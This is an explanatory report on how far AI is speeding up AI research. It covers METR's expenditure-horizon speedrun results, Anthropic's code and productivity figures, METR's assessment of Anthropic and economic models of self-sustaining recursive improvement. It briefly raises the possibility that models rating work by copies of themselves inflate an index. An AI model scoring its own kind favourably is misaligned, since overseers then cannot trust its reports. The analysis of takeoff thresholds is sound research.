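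It also falls short of a closed loop. Every round started from the same human-checked workspace, and only the search plan and a log of findings carried over. The newly trained Nemotron did not become the agent that ran the next round. *RSI-Prime* (2026) aims to supply this missing step by using records of complete training experiments to make a model better at running them.

*EvoTrainer* (2026) also has an agent revise a training recipe, along with the diagnostic tools used to interpret each run. In mathematics, coding and software engineering, the agent's recipes matched or outperformed human-engineered recipes for reinforcement learning. People still approved the costly runs.

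### What $10,000 of agent work buys

Matching a human recipe doesn't show whether the agent was worth its cost. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that accounts for cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a human specialist would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the specialist only below that budget.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. The contest suits this purpose because progress is steady and easy to check. It probably also makes agents look better at AI research than they are, since much of that research has no single number to improve.

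To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had put about 142 hours into six records that together gained 9.8 percent, or roughly 14 hours for each one percent. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, then scaled the estimates up because they fell short of the contributors' figures. The adjusted estimates came to about 16 hours for each one percent since early 2025, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The earliest records cost only about $200 per one percent, because contributors were mostly bringing in techniques from elsewhere. After that, the cost per one percent held steady while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. People apparently hadn't yet hit diminishing returns, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

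METR then budgeted up to $10,000 for each of six models, covering both the model's running costs and its experiments. The models started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Training times vary by chance, so METR afterwards did at least 40 reruns of every solution reported as progress.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added nothing, and their apparent gains were noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best were GPT-5.5, which gained about 1 percent and had a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gained about 1.5 percent and had a horizon of $3,300. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a gain of about 4 percent.

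Extra spending on the newer models always brought some further gain. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same gain, even when budgets were well into the thousands of dollars, so repeating the gain from raising the budget from $1,000 to $2,000 took another $2,000. An efficient laboratory would switch to people before the horizon, at the point where the next dollar buys more from a person than from the agent. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR expects that a more economical set-up would achieve the same gains for less money but doubts that it would make them much larger.

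The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the two best agents' ideas good enough to include, though these accounted for only 50 to 60 percent of the speed-up. He called a faster way of loading data, found by GPT-5.5, the "coolest one". He would have rejected others as brittle, such as one that froze part of the network just before the run reached its target. He described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" that would be of little use for other models. GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 variants, mostly different settings of the same few quantities.

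The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. If one percent costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon grows to $14,400. Record 78 already contained some AI-made improvements, which left less for the agents to find. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out, METR also did not test the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

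### Why the easy gains run out

If an agent can gain one percent more cheaply than a person, it seems that running it four times should gain four percent. Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, explain why it doesn't with a model of apple picking. The apples are possible improvements. A person can reach all of them, slowly, while an agent picks fast but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is:

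remaining = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

- λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach.
- x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents.
- r_H and r_A are the rates at which a dollar spent on each finds apples.

The first term covers the low apples, which both the agent and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can. Suppose the agent can reach 30 percent of the apples and picks ten times as fast per dollar as a person, with rates of 1 and 0.1 per $1,000. For $1,000, the agent alone picks 19 percent of the apples and a person alone about 10 percent. For $10,000, the agent reaches its limit of 30 percent, while the person picks 63 percent. They pick the same share at about $3,400, which is the expenditure horizon. But it is best to switch from the agent to the person much sooner, after spending about $1,350.

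A second run of the same agent searches branches that the first has already cleared. If a stronger model raises λ, the share of the tree the agent can reach, from 30 to 50 percent, the new agent can clear another fifth of the tree before its gains flatten too. Each release therefore brings a jump rather than a lasting increase in speed, and people who resume work afterwards still pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother because new models arrive often, human discoveries create new low branches, and people also use AI as an assistant.

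The model fits the kinds of improvement agents have found. In the speedrun, people invented Muon, a new method of adjusting the weights, which cut training time by 21 percent and has since spread to much larger models. Two AI-made contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe gained about 1 percent each by replacing slow code with standard faster operations. When Andrej Karpathy ran an agent on his own small training program in March 2026, it tried about 700 changes in two days and kept around 20, which together gained 11 percent. He had tuned that program himself, but it had not been through a contest with dozens of entrants, so more easy improvements may have been left.

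The idea of a fixed reach fits METR's spending curves less well. It implies a ceiling, but the newer models were still improving slowly after thousands of dollars of spending. They may have been approaching a ceiling that $10,000 was too little to reveal, or their reach may have no sharp limit, and harder improvements may just take longer to find.

When the apples are improvements to AI, picking them extends the next model's reach. Suppose a new model reaches 10 percentage points more of the tree than the last. If the improvements it finds there extend its successor's reach by another 15 points, the steps get larger. If they add only 5, the steps shrink and reach levels off. The outcome depends on how densely improvements are packed just above the current reach. Cunningham and Shetty offer this version only as a proof of concept and do not estimate that density.

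## How much AI now speeds up AI research

In the experiments above, agents mostly worked alone on one program or one training run. At the companies that build the leading models, people and AI share the work, which makes AI's contribution harder to measure. The published figures cover how much of the code AI writes, how much of the work it leads, how much staff think it raises their productivity, and how fast the models improve.

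The share of code AI writes can differ widely from how much it speeds up research. Suppose a researcher spends half her week coding and AI makes coding instantaneous. AI now writes all of her code, but she finishes projects only twice as fast, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. If she must also wait for a training run on the same number of chips as last year, the speedup is smaller.

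### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is the source of the best-known figures on code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. This share is a poor measure of speed, because a programmer who spends all day steering Claude through a job she could have done by hand in a day raises the share without saving time.

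The volume of code says more. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this would mean for research if the new code were as good as the old. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model:

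research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

That formula fixes how easily code can stand in for other work. In reality, extra code might be nearly useless without more thinking, or it might replace thinking, as when a researcher tries twenty variants instead of reasoning about which one will work. Kwa therefore varied the elasticity of substitution, which is higher the more easily one kind of work replaces the other:

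| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The result barely changes because researchers adjust their hours. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they spend less time on it, so eight times as much code means that AI has sped up each hour of coding by far more than eightfold. That frees time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up per hour produces the same volume. The researcher in the earlier example, whose projects need code and other work in fixed proportions, could only have doubled her code. An eightfold rise therefore rules out fixed proportions, if the extra lines are worth as much as the old ones.

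Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines of code may well overstate the gain in research output. In a METR trial with open-source programmers in early 2025, those who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce it to about 4.4. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, the gain in research output falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to build things they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

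But wordiness probably doesn't explain most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Kwa's central estimate for researchers' output is about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Claude checked his mathematics, but no second person did.

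Even a correct figure for researchers would overstate the speed-up of the company, because research also needs compute. Kwa borrows a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research by about 1.8 times. Doubling the pace would require making them 3.5 times as productive. This may be why Anthropic could report an enormous increase in code but say in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI.

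### Work that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervise the work counted as led by Claude. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If these models overrate what other copies of themselves have done, the index is too high, and the error could grow over time if later models rated later work.

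The rise is nevertheless steep, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the evidence from Anthropic, cites Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data are a thin basis for this projection. The jobs easiest to hand over probably went first, so the rise may slow. The index also tracks who leads the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude takes over a project that a person would have completed just as quickly, its share rises without speeding up research.

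OpenAI uses a different measure. In *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that agents had needed human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. They therefore completed fewer than half of those successful tasks unaided, and the share of all attempts must be even smaller.

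### What staff report, and a trial that contradicted programmers

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than these. In March 2026, the median respondent to a company survey claimed four times the output. By October, staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

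Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even the figure from March, taken literally, would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having every technical employee do four hours of work, including thinking, writing and meetings, in each hour. Redwood considers this very unlikely. By Greenblatt's rule, making researchers four times as productive would more than double the pace of research, and making them twelve times as productive would nearly quadruple it. Even the smaller speedup is hard to reconcile with the system card that Anthropic published a month later.

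People who report large speed-ups from AI may be accurately describing how much faster they work, which can exceed the gain in the value of their work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Part of the difference comes from work that people would otherwise skip. If AI makes a chart in ten minutes that would have taken five hours by hand, the speed-up is thirtyfold. But if the researcher would have spent at most twenty minutes to get the chart, the gain in value is at most twofold.

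People can also misjudge whether AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR took issues that experienced open-source programmers were due to work on and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. AI made the programmers about 20 percent slower on average, but they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the programmers used much weaker models and some had little experience of working with AI. When METR later wanted to run a similar trial, programmers were so attached to their AI tools that the design no longer worked. In Kwa's account, this is evidence that the newer tools help, though it also removes the best way to measure how much. The programmers' misjudgement still matters because most later estimates rely partly on people's impressions. Kwa's calculation relies on them indirectly, since it assumes that researchers choose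 well between coding and other work. It would therefore overestimate the productivity of someone who writes more code because it has become fun.

Surveys can understate AI's role too. Anthropic's February risk report cited a staff survey in arguing that the danger from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the danger was very low, but based on other evidence.

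### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of roughly two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

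METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research organisation Epoch that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this scale before and after October 2025, and its main estimate is that they have improved 1.9 times as fast since then.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
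| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× unsurprising |

The confidence interval covers only statistical error within a single analysis. The choice of analysis matters more, since it can reduce the estimated acceleration almost to nothing. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

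The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside the company can test. METR's data include three unreleased models, labelled Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models. Although thezvi finds the acceleration convincing, he accepts that data from the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

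All these figures concern "well-specified" tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a program or a language model can grade these tasks, while "messy" tasks have goals that are harder to define. Reinforcement learning works best on well-specified tasks, so models may have improved faster on them than elsewhere. METR accepts that it could be overstating the acceleration as a result. It also suspects that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 percent higher than measured, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6.

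The estimate may also be too low, because some of the growth rates METR examined had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact. METR had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to make a large acceleration unlikely, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for the finding, but the problems with the baseline remain.

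Anthropic's compute has been growing too, but steady growth can't explain why its models began improving faster. If training compute triples every year and each tripling adds about the same amount to the index, compute adds the same amount each year before and after October 2025. Compute would make the curve steeper only if it grew faster, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Faster growth in the compute used to run experiments, which is a separate input, could still have helped.

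Because Anthropic's outside inputs were growing, including a steady rise in compute, the doubling doesn't establish self-sustaining acceleration. The company's pace might fall if compute stopped growing, even with the same AI systems helping its researchers.

It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration AI caused than whether there was any. METR guesses that AI's share was about 80 percent as of October 2026, with substantial uncertainty. This share can't be calculated from the benchmark curve, which would look the same if better management or a few exceptional researchers had caused the acceleration. METR had to rely on interviews, staff surveys and internal measures, and it gave the informal polls on Slack very little weight. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the faster pace began in late 2025. AI's share has grown since, which a single rate for the whole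 year can't show.

Outsiders cannot properly check the attribution. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That reason is plausible, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about the attribution, where the published numbers are weakest.

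METR's independence therefore matters more than usual. It took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free for the work. One team member had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic refused a few requests for data and cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed all this itself, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. On balance, the evidence for a real acceleration on well-specified tasks is fairly good, but the 80 percent figure is an informed opinion.

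### How the finding compares with Anthropic's own

METR's doubling does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's earlier statements, because METR's figure of about two includes every cause. In its April system card, Anthropic considered whether AI itself had caused a sustained doubling of the overall pace. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 or 1.8 times the old rate, depending on how the credit is divided among causes. That is just under Anthropic's threshold, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could be well above or below it. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is also compatible with METR's range.

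METR thought Anthropic had been too reassuring over the summer. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the level at which Anthropic's policy calls for an early warning. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

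Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, as thezvi points out. The doubling was at one company and on gradable tasks, and METR's figure is lower when all developers are included, so other companies may not have sped up as much.

### What people still do

At Anthropic, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI there could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. The Next Web reports that one of the company's engineers hadn't written any code in five months but still had plenty of work getting Claude to write it.

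According to the April system card, the acceleration was in engineering rather than research judgement. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Mythos Preview a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Since a person can get that far in a working day, the original code must contain a good deal of waste. In METR's speedrun, where people had already spent two years removing waste from the code, the best agents gained about 1 percent.

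To test judgement, Anthropic showed models research sessions up to just before the researcher took a wrong turn, then compared each model's proposed next step with the researcher's. Mythos Preview's proposal was better 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This is progress between models, but it doesn't show that Mythos has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test uses only moments when the researcher went wrong. A second researcher of the same ability would also tend to beat the first one's worst decisions. A fair comparison would also need ordinary moments, including those where the researcher's choice was excellent.

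*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on complete research projects, with nobody supplying that judgement along the way. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original authors rejected both results. The agents had done all the engineering, so they evidently did not fail for lack of programming skill. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard on a different approach to it.

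METR found a similar weakness in a task from its own field. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of abilities that matter for AI research. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may have a high standard for a useful evaluation, since they design evaluations for a living and have probably thought of the obvious ones, but a model would have to meet that standard to do their job.

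For now, people choose the research questions, step in when an agent gets stuck and decide whether to believe a result. Knowing how much of their week this takes would help show how far AI can speed up research. If researchers at Anthropic now spend only a sixth of their time on code, then under Kwa's model, code is a poor substitute for the rest of their work, and even faster coding would help them little. If they spend most of their time on code, they have found ways to replace some of that other work with more code. Anthropic could find out by recording how its researchers spend their time.

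## When improvement speeds itself up and when it fizzles out

METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. That pace may keep rising, hold steady or fall back towards the old one, depending on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next and how much harder the next one is to find. Economists had equations for this balance long before anyone applied them to AI, and much of the current disagreement is about which numbers to put into them.

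### Growth that depends on the level already reached

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given capability needs half as much training compute. In the simplest model of the loop, which Ord sets out before criticising it, the speed of progress depends only on how far progress has already got:

rate of change of A = k × A^p

The constant k sets the pace of growth and the exponent p sets the shape of the curve. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If p is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, as an animal population does while food is plentiful. If p is above 1, A grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date.

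The exponent also fixes how the doubling time changes, since each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | Each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last | Each takes equally long | Each takes 1.25 times as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent p | 1.32 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Fifth doubling | 4.9 months | 12 months | 29 months |
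| Tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 12 months | 89 months |
| All ten doublings | 54 months | 120 months | 399 months |

In the accelerating case, the total time can never exceed 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into five years. The twentieth doubling would take about five days. No laboratory trains and tests a new AI model that fast, so the real process would diverge from the model's prediction well before the five years were up. In the slowing case, A still reaches a thousand times its starting level, after 33 years.

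With this formula, anything faster than exponential growth runs to infinity. Ord shows that this comes from the decision to use a power of A. If the rate of change is some other function f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of the times spent on every small step along the way:

time to infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting level upwards

When f(A) is A × log A, growth follows the milder acceleration, in which the nth doubling takes roughly twelve months divided by n. It overtakes every exponential, but A never becomes infinite because the doubling times add up without limit. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because it needs p to be exactly 1, which makes the range of cases just beyond it look too narrow to matter. Ord objects that this impression comes mostly from the choice of formula.

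### Two drags on research, and AI as the researcher

So far the model has no researchers in it. The economist Charles Jones added them in 1995, in a theory of economic growth that several recent models of self-improvement take as their starting point:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many people working at once make less than twice as much progress.
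- β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 52 percent, and each doubling of A then cuts it by 29 percent. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate therefore keeps falling. Jones argued that technology has nevertheless grown steadily because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, kept growing too. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research labour supports λ ÷ β doublings of A. The ratio λ ÷ β is called the returns to research.

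The same equation shows why a burst of faster progress may not last. Suppose the returns to research are 1 and AI causes a one-time, permanent tenfold increase in total research effort. Efficiency grows much faster for a while, but the easy ideas run out sooner, so growth slows to its old rate. Efficiency ends up ten times as high as it would otherwise have been. If it used to triple every year, the laboratory is then about two years ahead of its old path and stays there. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the boost to research keeps growing because of the progress it produces.

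That becomes possible when AI supplies the research labour. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work, so L is the available compute multiplied by A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of change of A = δ × compute^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is held constant, this has the same form as the simple model, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the speed of discovery by 2^λ, but it also makes further ideas scarcer, which divides that speed by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns to research, λ ÷ β, exceed one.

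Some researchers use the letter r for the ratio λ ÷ β, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either can show whether growth accelerates, but they imply different speeds. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the ratio is still 1.2 but the exponent is only 1.05. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model reaches infinity after about 15 years in the first case and about 29 in the second.

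This version assumes that AI does all the research. Ord mentions that Davidson and Houlden (2025) worked out the more complicated case in which people and AI share the work and AI's share grows. He also points out that A measures efficiency here, so the model describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same quality, and "labour explosion" is a more accurate name for the result than "intelligence explosion". Real systems could also put some effort into becoming more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

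### Estimating the returns to research

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but their ratio, the returns to research, can be estimated from historical growth. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues count human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers as effort, and weight the growth of each by its share of spending.

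Growth in human and experimental inputs is known only roughly. Staff numbers at the leading companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues settle on a tripling of effort each year. The estimates they collect for algorithmic efficiency vary far more, partly because some cover only pretraining and others the whole process of making a model. Dividing each by a tripling of effort gives these returns:

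| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use | 3× | 1.0 |
| The whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| The whole process, 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

The published data are consistent with returns well below one and well above it. If AI did all the research, progress would fizzle out at the lowest figure and keep accelerating at the highest. Cunningham and colleagues adopt a value of exactly one, but they get it by dividing one rounded growth rate by another, so it doesn't show that AI research is right at the boundary between those outcomes.

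There is clearer evidence that better algorithms don't speed up their own discovery enough to make progress accelerate while people do the research. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson (2025) among those who find the same for software. In their Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson examine what changes when AI replaces the human researchers. They consider systems that could run the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model, and the hypothesis that such systems would set off a runaway feedback loop in software.

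The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress now takes more research spending. They estimate a model of the loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which lowers the chance of an explosion. It does, but in Jones's equation ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and the loop can still accelerate if β is small enough compared with λ. Rising spending per unit of progress isn't enough on its own to show whether β is that small.

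### A threshold that can be checked

Halving the compute needed for AI work helps research, but a more capable model may also do work that the old one couldn't. Cunningham and colleagues therefore model a feedback loop in which more efficient algorithms speed up research by making AI more capable. Tracing a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency through this loop gives their condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

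1. The rise changes the speed of discovery directly, by 1 − β percent, because it adds to what researchers can build on but also uses up ideas.
2. It raises the capability of the next model by some percentage, c.
3. Each 1 percent of capability raises research effort by some percentage, e, so effort rises by e × c percent.
4. The extra effort raises the speed of discovery by a further λ × e × c percent.

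Growth accelerates if the speed of discovery rises by more than the 1 percent that efficiency itself has risen, so that (1 − β) + λ × e × c is greater than 1. Moving 1 − β to the other side and dividing by β leaves three factors:

(λ ÷ β) × e × c > 1

The first factor is the returns to research, which they set at 1. The third, c, comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, of which Anthropic's AECI is a version. Across models, the index rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope of that line puts c at about 6.5. This treats a doubling of efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of compute. Multiplying the two factors gives 6.5, so e must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. That means a model that scores one point higher must raise total research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would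 hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made research 15 percent more productive.

With a slope of 6.5, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If returns are 1, doubling efficiency again requires doubling research effort. At the threshold, then, each 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is just enough to keep improvement from slowing.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the period from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, to the release of Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Even if that figure were right, speed would have doubled twice in 16 points, or once every 8 points, which is about 9 percent per point. The strength of the loop would then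 be 4.5 ÷ 8, a little under 0.6, where 1 is needed.

Nine percent is an upper estimate. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high, for reasons suggested by the surveys. The gain is also in people's work, which is only part of research effort. Greenblatt's rule gives labour a weight of 0.55, so a fourfold gain in labour becomes a 2.1-fold gain in research, or about 5 percent per point.

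The 15 percent threshold is much less certain than it looks, and the true figure could be higher or lower. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent upper estimate. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort were growing tenfold a year while efficiency only tripled, the returns would be about 0.5 and the threshold about 32 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration "very rough" and say the model itself may be wrong.

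They also expect e to be rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points would hide this. If the first 12 points had doubled research effort and the last 4 had doubled it again, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the last 4 would have brought 17 percent each, enough to pass the threshold. The calibration is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the last few months.

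A second way to estimate e doesn't rely on what people say about their own productivity. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input indicates how much that input contributes. Cunningham and colleagues show that e then equals the share spent on running AI researchers multiplied by γ, which measures the value of better models relative to more copies. Older data put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so a one-point improvement is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers of the old quality. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI if γ is 0.3, and even the whole budget would fall just short if γ is 0.15. This check is also rough, because companies don't publish the share and the value of γ combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, but it suggests that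 the share is worth watching.

### Loops that the calibration leaves out

The three factors cover one way AI can improve AI, but there are others. For example, AI can make finished models cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, which then work on both training and running costs. Cunningham and colleagues find that the two loops together could pass the threshold even if the main one were too weak alone. They think the second loop contributes little at present, because the agents in METR's speedrun gained little from spending beyond the low thousands of dollars.

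In a slower loop, better models earn more revenue, which buys chips and data for the next ones. An April 2026 paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek gives a general test for systems with several such loops. The test uses a table showing how much a 1 percent increase in each accumulating stock, such as algorithms, chips or data, speeds up the growth of each of the others. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds one.

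Applied to AI companies, and with some simplifying assumptions, the test reduces to a sum:

main research loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1

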